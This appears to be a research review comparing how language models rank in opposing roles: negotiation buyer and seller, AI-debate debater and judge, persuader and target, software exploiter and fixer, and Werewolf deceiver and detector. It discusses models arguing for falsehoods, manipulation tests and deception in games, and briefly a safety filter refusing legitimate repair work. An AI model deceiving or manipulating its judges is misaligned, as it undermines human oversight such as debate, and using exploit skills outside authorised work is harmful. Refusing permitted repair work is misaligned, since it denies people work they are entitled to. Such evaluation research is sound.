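The contrast between Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2 does not show that Qwen models in general buy well and sell badly. In TERMS-Bench, Qwen3.6-Plus ranked seventh as a seller and ninth as a buyer. The pattern could have failed to recur because the model was different, the game was simpler, or the opponent followed fixed rules.

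Two models from the same provider can rank the same way in both roles. When Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, the larger model did better as both buyer and seller. GPT-5.2 took 52.3% of the surplus when buying from GPT-5-mini, compared with 41.9% when GPT-5-mini was the buyer. GPT-5.2 kept 64.8% when selling to GPT-5-mini, compared with 58.1% when GPT-5-mini was the seller. Liang and Xu also point to Project Deal, an experiment in which Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of Anthropic employees. The more capable models sold for more and bought for less.

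General ability can therefore improve a model's results in both roles, as it seems to have done across most of TERMS-Bench. When models are close in general ability, a particular habit, such as pricing from cost, can more easily decide how they rank in one role.

### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing the other side's priorities helps a negotiator as buyer or seller. The task was a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. Each side's preferences varied at random between trials. The buyer, the seller, both or neither received a ranked summary of the other side's preferences, and each condition had 100 trials with Qwen3-235B.

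When a deal has several terms, this information should help both sides find better trades. If the buyer cares most about the warranty and the seller about the price, the seller can offer a longer warranty for a higher price. A seller who knows the buyer's priorities should be in an especially good position to ask for something valuable in exchange.

However, buyers did better and sellers did worse whenever at least one side was informed, even when only the seller had the information. Cosentino and colleagues scored each outcome from 0, where a side would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract. The two sides' combined score rose only from 1.096 with no information to 1.148 when both were informed, so the information helped them find slightly better contracts but didn't reliably help the side that had it.

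The informed models identified the other side's priorities early and accurately in their reasoning. To see where these models lost their advantage, the researchers compared each offer with the one before it. One score measured how far the new offer moved towards what the model believed the other side wanted, and another measured how far it moved towards the model's own top priorities. A good trade should do both, but the models often made concessions without getting enough in return.

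When the models had to plan each offer by first naming a term to give up and a term to demand, their individual offers looked more strategic, but the final contracts were no more efficient. The final agreement was also much more strongly connected to the first price mentioned than to the two sides' actual priorities.

These results show that information can help a model in one role and hurt it in the other, but they cannot show whether good sellers are good buyers, because the same model played both sides. The accommodating seller resembles Qwen3-Max in the supply-chain game, but the problem may not be specific to Qwen, since the researchers repeated their experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

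TERMS-Bench also suggests that knowing more about an opponent doesn't reliably improve a model's results. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave models the exact probabilities of the opponent's reservation price, urgency and attitude, calculated from its behaviour so far. This closed 18% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and the best strategy the researchers could compute, but only 1% for Claude Opus 4.7, and it made GPT-4o-mini's results worse. Testing how well a model understands its opponent would therefore be a poor substitute for having it negotiate as both buyer and seller.

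## Are the models that argue best also the best judges of a debate?

Few studies have tested the same models in every role of a debate, so there is no firm answer yet. In the most direct test, which used 13 models, more capable models were better judges but did not get higher ratings as debaters. Those debater ratings are weak evidence about arguing skill, however, because each model seems to have debated a copy of itself. Persuasion experiments suggest that models differ more in how easily they are persuaded than in how well they persuade, although some newer tests also find large differences between persuaders.

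### Two debaters and a judge

AI debate is a proposed way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger models. Two models defend opposing answers to a question. The judge reads their arguments and picks an answer, often without being able to see the text the question is about.

One debater argues for the true answer and the other for a false one. The judge and the honest debater both succeed if the judge picks the true answer; otherwise, the dishonest debater succeeds. In Mini-Mafia, the detective has the role of the honest debater, the mafioso that of the dishonest debater, and the villager that of the judge.

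Researchers often combine the two debating roles in one score. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines a debater's win rate as the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer, averaged over both sides because some answers are easier to defend. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025), every pair of debaters also argues both sides. Arguing both sides is fair to the debaters, but with a combined score, a model that defends truths well and falsehoods badly can score the same as a model with the opposite strengths.

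### Ratings for judges and debaters

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater. The debates lasted three rounds and covered 20 questions from each of four data sets. The researchers recorded how often each judge beat each debater, then chose the two sets of Elo ratings that best predicted those results. They compared the ratings with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard they used as a measure of general ability.

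On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models' ratings as judges rose with their general ability, while their ratings as debaters stayed constant. The pattern was similar for questions about long texts and for logic problems. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, both ratings stayed mostly constant.

The same study included a version of Mafia with five villagers and one mafioso. Models' ratings in both roles rose roughly in line with their general ability, but villager ratings rose more steeply. Engels and colleagues conclude that general ability improves detection more than deception, the opposite of what Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded from *Among Us*. The steeper rise may be partly due to team size, since a model plays all five villagers but only one mafioso.

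### Why the debaters' ratings may be flat

Each result in the debate experiment is for one judge model and one debater model, which implies that the same model argued both sides. The debater's rating then measures how often judges pick the false answer when two copies of that model argue. A better model makes both the false case and the true case stronger.

Suppose a debater has skill t at arguing for the truth and f at arguing for a falsehood, and a judge has skill v. A simple model of the result is

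log-odds that the judge picks the true answer = v + t − f

The table below uses a judge with v = 0, a weak debater with t = 0.5 and f = 0, and a strong debater with t = 2.5 and f = 2.

| Argues for the truth | Argues for the falsehood | Judge picks the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 62% |
| Strong | Strong | 62% |
| Strong | Weak | 92% |
| Weak | Strong | 18% |

The strong debater would win 87% of its debates against the weak one, averaged over both sides, but the two get the same rating in a test where each debates a copy of itself. Engels and colleagues say the flat line is expected because debate is adversarial.

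*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) ran debate tournaments between four older models, and the weakest debater was also the weakest judge. With GPT-4o as judge, Mistral Large won 215 debates, GPT-4o Mini 191, Mixtral 8×7B 126 and Mistral 7B 68. Six of the seven judges ranked the debaters in this order. The seventh, Mistral 7B, could not tell them apart. One very weak model is little evidence of how stronger models would rank in the two roles.

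The questions could also have kept debaters' ratings close together. If even a weak model can recite a popular misconception convincingly, a stronger one has little room to do better. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because debaters' ratings were also close on the long texts and the logic problems. But the BoolQ questions failed to separate models in either role, and 20 questions per data set allow only rough estimates.

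A judge's rating may likewise reflect knowledge of the answers instead of skill at weighing arguments, especially on TruthfulQA, where a strong judge may know the answer before the debate begins. The judges could not read the long texts, so the similar trend on that task is better evidence that the skill itself improves.

### How different slopes affect the rankings

If general ability alone determined a model's ratings as debater and judge, and both ratings rose with it, the models would rank in the same order in both roles, even if one rating rose faster than the other. The rankings differ because the ratings scatter around the lines that relate them to ability. The shallower a line is, the more the scatter affects the order.

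Let r_J be the correlation between judge ratings and general ability, and r_D the same correlation for debaters. If the scatter in one role is unrelated to the scatter in the other, then

correlation between the roles = r_J × r_D

The 13 models' general ratings have a standard deviation of about 79 points. The slopes in the next table and the 50-point scatter around each line are invented.

| Judge slope | Debater slope | Correlation between roles | Pairs that change order |
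|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 37% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Models' rankings reverse more often when skill in both roles rises slowly with general ability than when it rises quickly in one role and slowly in the other, so how shallow the slopes are matters more than the difference between them. If debating skill does not change with general ability, the best judge is as likely as any other model to be the worst debater. Skill in the two roles could be more correlated than these slopes suggest if something besides general ability, such as training on arguments, helps a model in both. Engels and colleagues compare each role with general ability but do not report how the two roles correlate with each other.

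### Do better debaters make judges more accurate?

Two earlier studies had encouraging results for debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) state their main finding in the title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. Debate gave better results on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned to argue for a true or false answer.

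Engels and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that stronger debaters can make judges more accurate, and say their own results are consistent with this. But if debaters' ratings are flat, stronger debaters left the judges' accuracy about the same. In the simple model above, better debaters help the judge only if t rises faster than f. More capable models more often believe the true answer, so this could happen if models argue better for what they believe, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found.

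The judge also has to make good use of the debate. Two papers whose titles state their findings seem to disagree on whether weak judges can do this: *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Both findings may be true, because a judge can be weaker than the debaters without being a weak model overall.

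A judge might also favour text from its own model family, which would raise the debater ratings of models whose family does much of the judging. This bias should largely cancel out when both debaters are the same model, as they seem to be in the experiment by Engels and colleagues. It is a bigger risk in tournaments between different models, but in the four-model tournament, GPT-4o gave more wins to Mistral Large than to GPT-4o Mini, which is from its own family.

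Judges from the same model family tend to agree with each other. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) had several models score debate responses on qualities such as relevance and clarity. The average correlation was 0.84 between two Claude models' scores and 0.77 between two GPT models' scores, while small Llama judges correlated with the leading models at only 0.17 to 0.27. Agreement within a family could mean that its models share a bias or that they are all accurate, and it does not show that they favor arguments from their own family. Still, a panel of closely related judges may provide less independent evidence than its size suggests.

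### Persuading and resisting persuasion

More studies have tested models as both persuader and target. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, had models try to talk each other into accepting a claim. The target rates its agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. If agreement rises, the score is

(final − initial) / (5 − initial)

A target that moves from 2 to 4 therefore scores 0.67. If agreement falls, the score is negative. A model's average score as persuader measures its effectiveness, and its average as target measures its susceptibility.

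Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were about equally good persuaders, but GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to false claims. The models' ranking as persuaders stayed much the same across settings, but their ranking by resistance to persuasion changed. With one argument per conversation, GPT-4o was among the models most resistant to persuasion on matters of opinion. In longer conversations, it was easier to persuade than GPT-4o-mini.

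The gap between Llama and GPT-4o on false claims may be partly an artefact, because targets sometimes rated a reworded version of the claim. One such version was that the idea of growing watermelons in your stomach is a humorous way to teach people about nutrition. When Bozdag and colleagues asked the models to choose their stance on the exact claim from a list, GPT-4o's choice matched its earlier rating 92% of the time, while Llama's matched only 69% of the time.

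*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025), a master's thesis on nine small models, suggests that good persuaders may be easy to persuade. Mistral-Nemo was the best persuader and one of the two easiest models to persuade. A small DeepSeek model was the hardest to persuade and among the less effective persuaders. Llama-3.1-8B, however, did well both at persuading and at resisting persuasion. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant.

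Roy's measure also counts how far a target's beliefs moved, regardless of direction. An argument that backfires can therefore score as well as one that works, and a target that corrects a mistake looks as persuadable as one that comes to believe a false claim.

The models differed much more as targets than as persuaders. The best persuader moved beliefs about 26% more than the weakest, but the easiest target's beliefs moved roughly six times as far as the hardest's. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that susceptibility varied far more than the ability to persuade. In morally ambiguous scenarios, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B changed their original decision almost half the time, while other models mostly kept theirs.

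In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast when they ranked seven models by mathematical ability. Weaker models were easier to persuade, but stronger ones were not much better at persuading. The researchers attribute the small difference in persuasiveness to the simplicity of the questions, which may leave a better persuader with little to add.

Persuaders in that study were effective partly for reasons that had little to do with argument. Targets changed their answer 46% of the time when they saw only the persuader's message and 66% when they also saw its reasoning. The rate was still 62% when meaningless padding of the same length replaced the reasoning, and repeating the conclusion gave 71%. A ranking of persuaders could therefore partly reflect how much each one writes.

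A debate judge needs to accept true arguments as well as resist false ones. A target that never changes its mind gets a perfect score when every argument is false, but it would be useless as a judge in a debate where one side is right. Testing both abilities would require giving each model true and false arguments and scoring whether it ended up with the right answer.

### Ability and willingness to argue for a falsehood

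Newer models differ in how well they persuade. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on 15 models. Whenever a test needed a model to persuade, that model was GPT-4.1-mini, so the study measures how well models persuade but not how well they resist persuasion. In the five tests of honest persuasion, models' scores had rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.90 with general ability. The highest correlation came from an adapted version of the test by Bozdag and colleagues.

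Models ranked differently in tests of manipulation than in honest tests. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models in four of the five honest tests, but among the bottom two in all three reliable tests of manipulation. In one of the manipulation tests, it refused every game, and the researchers scored the refusals as failures to persuade.

Refusals can also be indirect. In a test that asked models to argue for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. That comparison may overstate its skill, because the claims it agreed to defend may have been easier. But its low overall score reflects reluctance more than a lack of skill.

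A debate that assigns a model the false side poses the same problem. The model may lose because it argues badly or because it won't argue for something it believes is false, and a score averaged over both sides doesn't distinguish the two. The length limit can also affect the ranking. One of the nine tests had a model defend a wrong answer in a debate with two others, and cut off each message at 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. When Dementaviciute and colleagues removed the limit, the new ranking correlated only 0.21 with the old one.

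## Do models that exploit software flaws also find and fix them?

Models that are good at exploiting software flaws have usually been good at fixing them too, at least when they work in the same harness. The clearest reversals in rank in cybersecurity tests come from comparing models in different harnesses, or from models that refuse to attack. Skill at finding flaws may be less closely tied to skill at exploiting them, but the main evidence for that comes from 24 exploitable flaws. The tests that score models on several of these tasks using the same flaws cover models released by February 2026, and a November 2026 test of newer models covers only defence.

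### Finding, exploiting and fixing

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets someone use software in a way its owner did not intend. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Lunary, an online platform where one customer could delete another's project because the code did not check who owned it. Finding the flaw means noticing the missing check without a tip. Exploiting it means deleting someone else's project, and fixing, or patching, it means adding the check.

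An exploit is easy to score because it either works or it doesn't. A fix has to pass two tests, which Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, combine as

score = S × F

S is 1 if the known attacks no longer work, and F is 1 if the program still passes its functional tests. Each is 0 if its own condition isn't met. Without F, an agent could get full marks by switching off the feature that contains the flaw.

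Finding flaws is harder to score. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The model being tested writes an audit report, and another language model checks how many of the flaws known to human auditors appear in it. False alarms don't lower the score. In BountyBench, the model has to supply an attack that works on the current code and fails once a particular flaw is fixed. This is better proof that the model found the flaw, but a model that spots a flaw and cannot exploit it gets no credit.

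The exploiter and the fixer never react to each other in these tests, but the models can still be compared fairly because they all face the same flaws in place of a common opponent.

### Exploiting and fixing the same flaws

BountyBench is a benchmark of 40 software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. In May 2025, Zhang, Ji and colleagues gave eight agents up to three attempts at each task. Five agents used a simple harness that the researchers wrote. The other three used a coding tool, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI.

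| Model | Harness | Found | Exploited | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | Researchers' own | 2 | 27 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 | Researchers' own | 0 | 22 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Researchers' own | 1 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Researchers' own | 1 | 15 | 20 |
| o3 | Researchers' own | 0 | 15 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 2 | 23 | 35 |
| o3 | Codex CLI | 5 | 19 | 36 |
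| o4-mini | Codex CLI | 2 | 13 | 36 |

Among the five models in the researchers' harness, success at exploiting flaws and success at fixing them have a correlation of 0.80. Only one of the ten pairs of models changes order between the two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro exploited one more flaw than DeepSeek-R1 and fixed two fewer. Gaps that small could easily be due to chance, and five models are too few to estimate the correlation well.

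Across all eight agents, the correlation falls to 0.12 and 11 of the 28 pairs change order. In ten of those 11 pairs, the two agents used different harnesses. In the largest reversal, o4-mini in Codex CLI exploited 14 fewer flaws than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the researchers' harness but fixed 12 more. Both gaps remain statistically significant after correcting for the search across 28 pairs.

The agents do change order, but each agent is a model running in a harness, and the harness could explain much of the change. Moving o3 from the researchers' harness to Codex CLI raised its fixes from 14 to 36 but its exploits only from 15 to 19. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited more flaws in the researchers' harness and fixed more in Claude Code, although the two runs also used different reasoning settings.

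Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that the commercial tools help models fix flaws because they have special functions for reading and editing files, which are less useful for building an attack. Refusals may also have lowered the attack scores. The models refused 11% to 14% of the time in Codex CLI, while o3 refused less than 1% in the researchers' harness.

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models in three harnesses on 80 flaws in C and C++ programs. To exploit a flaw, a model had to produce an input that triggers it. Each cell below shows the number of flaws exploited, then the number fixed.

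| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10, 27 | 7, 25 | 1, 16 |
| o3-mini | 8, 25 | 4, 10 | 1, 14 |
| GPT-4o | 3, 21 | 2, 12 | 0, 9 |

The models rank in the same order in both roles under SWE-agent. Under OpenHands, o3-mini exploited two more flaws than GPT-4o and fixed two fewer. When Lee and colleagues repeated one experiment with o3-mini in SWE-agent five times, the standard deviation was 7.9 percentage points, or about six flaws, so a two-flaw gap is little evidence of a real difference between the models. Most failed fixes under OpenHands were in the wrong format, so that harness is a poor test of how well a model understands flaws.

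### Finding and exploiting flaws in smart contracts

EVMbench's launch results in February 2026 seemed to show a reversal between finding flaws and exploiting them. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 found the most flaws (45.6%), while GPT-5.3-Codex exploited the most (72%) and fixed 41.5%.

The reversal disappeared within weeks. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reran the finding and exploiting tasks between February 28 and March 8, and Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.3-Codex in both. Opus 4.6 found 57 of 120 flaws, while GPT-5.3-Codex found 26 to 33, depending on its reasoning effort in Codex CLI. On the 24 flaws in the exploiting tasks, where an agent gets part of a point for draining part of the money, Opus 4.6 scored 14.0 points and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 9.9 to 11.9.

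The table below shows the eight models that Peng and colleagues tested in both roles with the same harness. The figures for the two GPT models are averages over four levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Harness | Found, of 120 | Exploited, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 57 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 42 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 37 | 8.7 |
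| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 35 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 32 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Codex CLI | 32 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex CLI | 29 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | OpenCode | 20 | 11.0 |

The correlation between finding and exploiting flaws is only about 0.3, and 13 of the 28 pairs of models change order between the two skills, close to the 14 expected if the skills were unrelated. Differences between harnesses cannot explain all of these reversals, because four of the eight pairs that shared a harness also change order. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.7 points higher than Opus 4.6 at exploiting flaws but found 22 fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 22 more flaws than Gemini 3 Pro but scored 3.3 points lower at exploiting them.

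None of the 13 reversals has a statistically significant gap in both roles. With 24 flaws, the margin of error on the difference between two exploit rates is about 27 percentage points, or more than six flaws. The true correlation between the two roles could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. Peng and colleagues conclude that a model's ranking in one role does not predict its performance in the other, and they advise auditors to choose different models for different stages. Their data are too noisy to support that general conclusion, but they are a good reason to test models in both roles.

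Some of the flaws in EVMbench may not be real. The audit firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the benchmark and found at least four "high severity" issues that nobody could exploit in practice. A model that correctly ignored them would lose points.

Peng and colleagues also collected 22 real thefts that happened after the models' release, so the models could not have seen them in training. Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools found it in 6. None of the five models tested as exploiters made a profitable attack in any of the cases, even with six hours per attempt, so the test cannot rank them as exploiters. These results date from March 2026 and are weak evidence of what models can exploit now.

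### Why success rates differ between roles

A model that fixes 60% of flaws and exploits 40% is not necessarily better at fixing than at exploiting, because the two jobs start from different information and the tests check the results differently.

| Test | What the exploiter gets | What the fixer gets | When a fix passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | Details of the flaw and the program that checks the attack | Details of the flaw | The supplied attack fails and the software still works |
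| SEC-bench | A description and a crash report | A description, the location of the crash and a working demonstration | The code compiles and the demonstration no longer triggers the flaw |
| EVMbench | A running copy of the contracts | The code | Attacks fail and the original tests still pass |
| CWE-bench | No exploiting role | The code and a description of likely threats | Attacks fail and functional tests still pass |

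What an agent is told about a flaw can affect its score more than whether its job is to find, exploit or fix it. In BountyBench, finding and exploiting both require a working attack, but only the exploiter gets a report on the flaw. The agents succeeded at 0% to 12.5% of the finding tasks and 32.5% to 67.5% of the exploiting tasks. Peng and colleagues recount that in EVMbench's own experiments, hints raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2% of flaws when told which mechanism was broken. Peng and colleagues left out the fixing role because most of the difficulty seemed to lie in finding the flaw.

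The set of flaws can also differ between tasks. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* lists 120 flaws for finding, 45 for fixing and 24 for exploiting. A higher success rate at exploiting could therefore mean that the 24 flaws are easier than the rest.

A model asked to fix a flaw may also find the fix without working it out. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* surveyed 13 benchmarks and data sets in October 2026 and reports that none fully restricts what an agent can access. Where the restrictions are weak, an agent can look up the real fix in the project's history. This would inflate fixing scores without necessarily affecting exploit scores. Weak checks also inflate fixing scores, since a fix can block the one attack tested and leave a variant open.

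Most of these differences are a form of role advantage, so they don't necessarily change how the models rank. The ranking can reverse only if something helps some models more than others.

One such difference is that an attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. Suppose ten programs have two flaws each. Model A finds one flaw in every program, and model B finds both flaws in five programs and none in the others. A can break into all ten programs but secure none, while B can break into five and secure those five. A therefore ranks first as an attacker and B ranks first as a defender, even though each finds ten flaws.

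On EVMbench, Opus 4.6 found 57 flaws in total, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools found 45. But each model found at least one flaw in 30 sets of contracts, out of 40 for Opus 4.6 and the 39 that Gemini completed. Opus 4.6 is clearly ahead if the aim is to find every flaw, but the two are level if one flaw is enough.

Retries can also change how models rank. An attacker can try several times and will know when an attack works. A defender with four fixes may not know which one is safe. It therefore makes sense to judge attackers by whether any of several attempts succeeds and defenders by their success rate on a single attempt. But comparing the two figures would make attack look easier than it is.

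### Attack and defence on different tasks

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested more recent models in July 2026, using the same harness but different tasks for attack and defence. The attack test, Cybench, has 39 hacking puzzles. The defence test, BOTS v1, has 31 questions about two simulated incidents, which the agent answers by searching computer logs. Each model tried every task three times. The scores below are for a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt.

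| Model | Attack score | Attack attempts refused, of 117 | Defence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 117 | 88.4% |

Fourteen of the 21 pairs change order, more than in any of the tests that use the same flaws for both roles. Refusals explain much of this. Claude Fable 5 scored zero because it refused every attack task, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 11 attempts that it did not refuse. These two models' attack scores reflect how they behave with their safeguards on, so they would be a poor basis for setting a capability threshold.

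Opus 4.8 refused only five attempts as an attacker and failed another 23, so refusals do not explain why GPT-5.5 beat it. A higher spending limit might narrow GPT-5.5's lead. Kassianik and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash kept improving as their budgets rose, while GPT-5.5 solved most of its puzzles cheaply. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 lifted DeepSeek's attack score from 76.1% to 86.4%.

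The 13-point defence gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is less certain than it looks. The scoring gives some questions more weight and deducts points for hints. Opus 4.8 answered 96.8% of the 31 questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 90.3%, a difference of two questions. The questions have also been public since 2017, and Kassianik and colleagues found that some models could answer many of them without looking at the logs.

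*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025), an older comparison of 21 models, also uses different tasks for each role. The models tried to take over a simulated network as attackers and judged whether pieces of code contained a flaw as defenders. Their average scores in the two roles have a correlation of 0.38, which rises to 0.68 without the three GPT-4.1 models. Those three scored 19 to 30 on one of the two sets of code, where random answers score 50, so they may have had trouble with the test's format.

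DefenderBench cannot rank models by how well they fix software flaws. Its score for fixing measures how closely the new code resembles the official fix, and most official fixes change very little. Copying the flawed code unchanged scored 83.2, while the best model scored 80.2.

### Defence scores from late 2026

The newest results come from CWE-bench, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues released on November 10, 2026. They planted new flaws in real open-source projects to create 250 tasks. In each task, an agent has an hour to find and fix the flaws without knowing what they are, where they are or how many there are. Each model made four independent attempts per task.

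| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 54.7% | 71.2% |
| Hy4 Preview | 47.3% | 64.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 45.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 45.4% | 64.8% |
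| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 64.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% |

These scores cannot show a reversal because no model acted as the attacker, but they do show how much rankings can change when the role stays the same. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published 100 of the tasks and kept the other 150 private. The models' rankings on the two sets have a correlation of 0.82, and 10 of the 55 pairs of models change order. A similar number of changes between attack and defence would therefore not be evidence that the roles differ.

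The best model also depends on the type of flaw. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each led in three of the ten classes of weakness, and Gemini 4 Argon led in two. Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and the reverse was true of 17 tasks. An attack test and a defence test could therefore rank two models in opposite orders just because the tests contain different mixtures of flaws.

The harness may matter here too. Three of the four leading models ran in their own developers' tools, while the seven lowest-ranked models all ran in OpenCode. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer removed cyberattack material from its training, came tenth, but it has no attack score on the same flaws, so its performance in the two roles can't be compared. Refusals count as failures, so a safety filter that mistakes repair work for an attack lowers a model's defense score.

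*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) also tests finding and fixing together, on 920 flaws. Adding an exploiting role to either benchmark, with the same models and harness, would provide the missing comparison of exploiting with finding and fixing for late 2026.

### Live contests between attackers and defenders

In a live contest, each team must break into the other's computer while protecting its own. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), from the company Alias Robotics, argues that such contests should replace hacking puzzles, which the company's agent had largely mastered, solving 41 of 45 at one event. A later paper with the same main title, *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), points out that live defenders must respond to attacks in progress, and that attackers can adapt as the defences change.

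Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 such matches of 15 minutes each. Claude Sonnet 4 played both the attacker and the defender on both teams. This is self-play, so it cannot rank models, but it shows how strongly the success rate of defence depends on its definition. The same 46 defences produce four different figures:

| What counts as a successful defence | Successes, of 46 | Rate |
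|---|---|---|
| The attacker did not get in | 33 | 72% |
| The defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54% |
| The defender fixed a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 24% |
| All of the above | 7 | 15% |

Balassone and colleagues found that defence was significantly more successful than attack when fixing one flaw was enough, but not when the services also had to stay up. Attackers got in 13 times, or 28% of the time. Defenders often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. A benchmark that scores fixes without checking the whole system would miss this damage.

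The researchers take the results as evidence against the view that AI gives attackers an inherent advantage. However, the defender had full administrative access to its machine, while the attacker started with only a network address. The time limit also cut some attacks short, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. The results therefore describe the balance between attack and defence in this particular game. Even within this game, the difference between the attackers' success rate and the defenders' success rate by the stricter measure could be anywhere from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'.

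*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) includes live contests in a broader set of tests. Agents succeeded in 20% to 40% of these contests, and performance varied by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on the combination of model and harness. Total scores from such contests combine attack and defence, so they cannot show a reversal in rank between the two. A match between only two models cannot show one even with separate scores.

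A contest with many attackers and many defenders avoids that problem. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes one from March and April 2026, for which participants submitted 21 attacking and 20 defending harnesses. Attackers tried to manipulate AI agents, for example into leaking private data. In a baseline test, attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven of the 21 scenarios and less than 20% in nine, so which role had the advantage depended heavily on the scenario. All the harnesses ran the same model, gpt-oss-20b, so the contest could compare harnesses but not models. Running the same harnesses with different models would test whether models rank differently as attackers and defenders when they face live opponents.

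## Why does skill in one role fail to carry over to the other?

Much of the skill does carry over. In the games and negotiations that tested the most models, scores in opposing roles usually correlate at about 0.6 to 0.8. The share of variation that two sets of scores have in common is the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half unexplained. Some of that is luck, and there are five main explanations for the rest. Refusals and harnesses have the strongest support, because either can move a score by tens of percentage points without changing what the model can do. There is less evidence that opposing roles need separate abilities, or that training has developed those abilities unevenly.

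### Different information and different work

A wolf in Werewolf knows who the other wolves are and has to keep its story consistent without revealing that knowledge. A villager knows only its own role and has to weigh what everyone else says. If these roles need different abilities, models should rank differently in each role even when they all play at full ability in the same harness, and the differences should appear for the same models in new games.

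In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how the two roles differ in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. They compared only ordinary wolves (1,394 speeches) with ordinary villagers (1,791), because some other players have special duties, such as reporting whom they investigated. The wolves used more words that express certainty and more that express uncertainty. Three people who did not know the speakers' roles rated 392 of the speeches on scales from 0 to 3. They scored wolves 0.42 points higher for defending themselves at disproportionate length and 0.32 points higher for presenting themselves as trustworthy.

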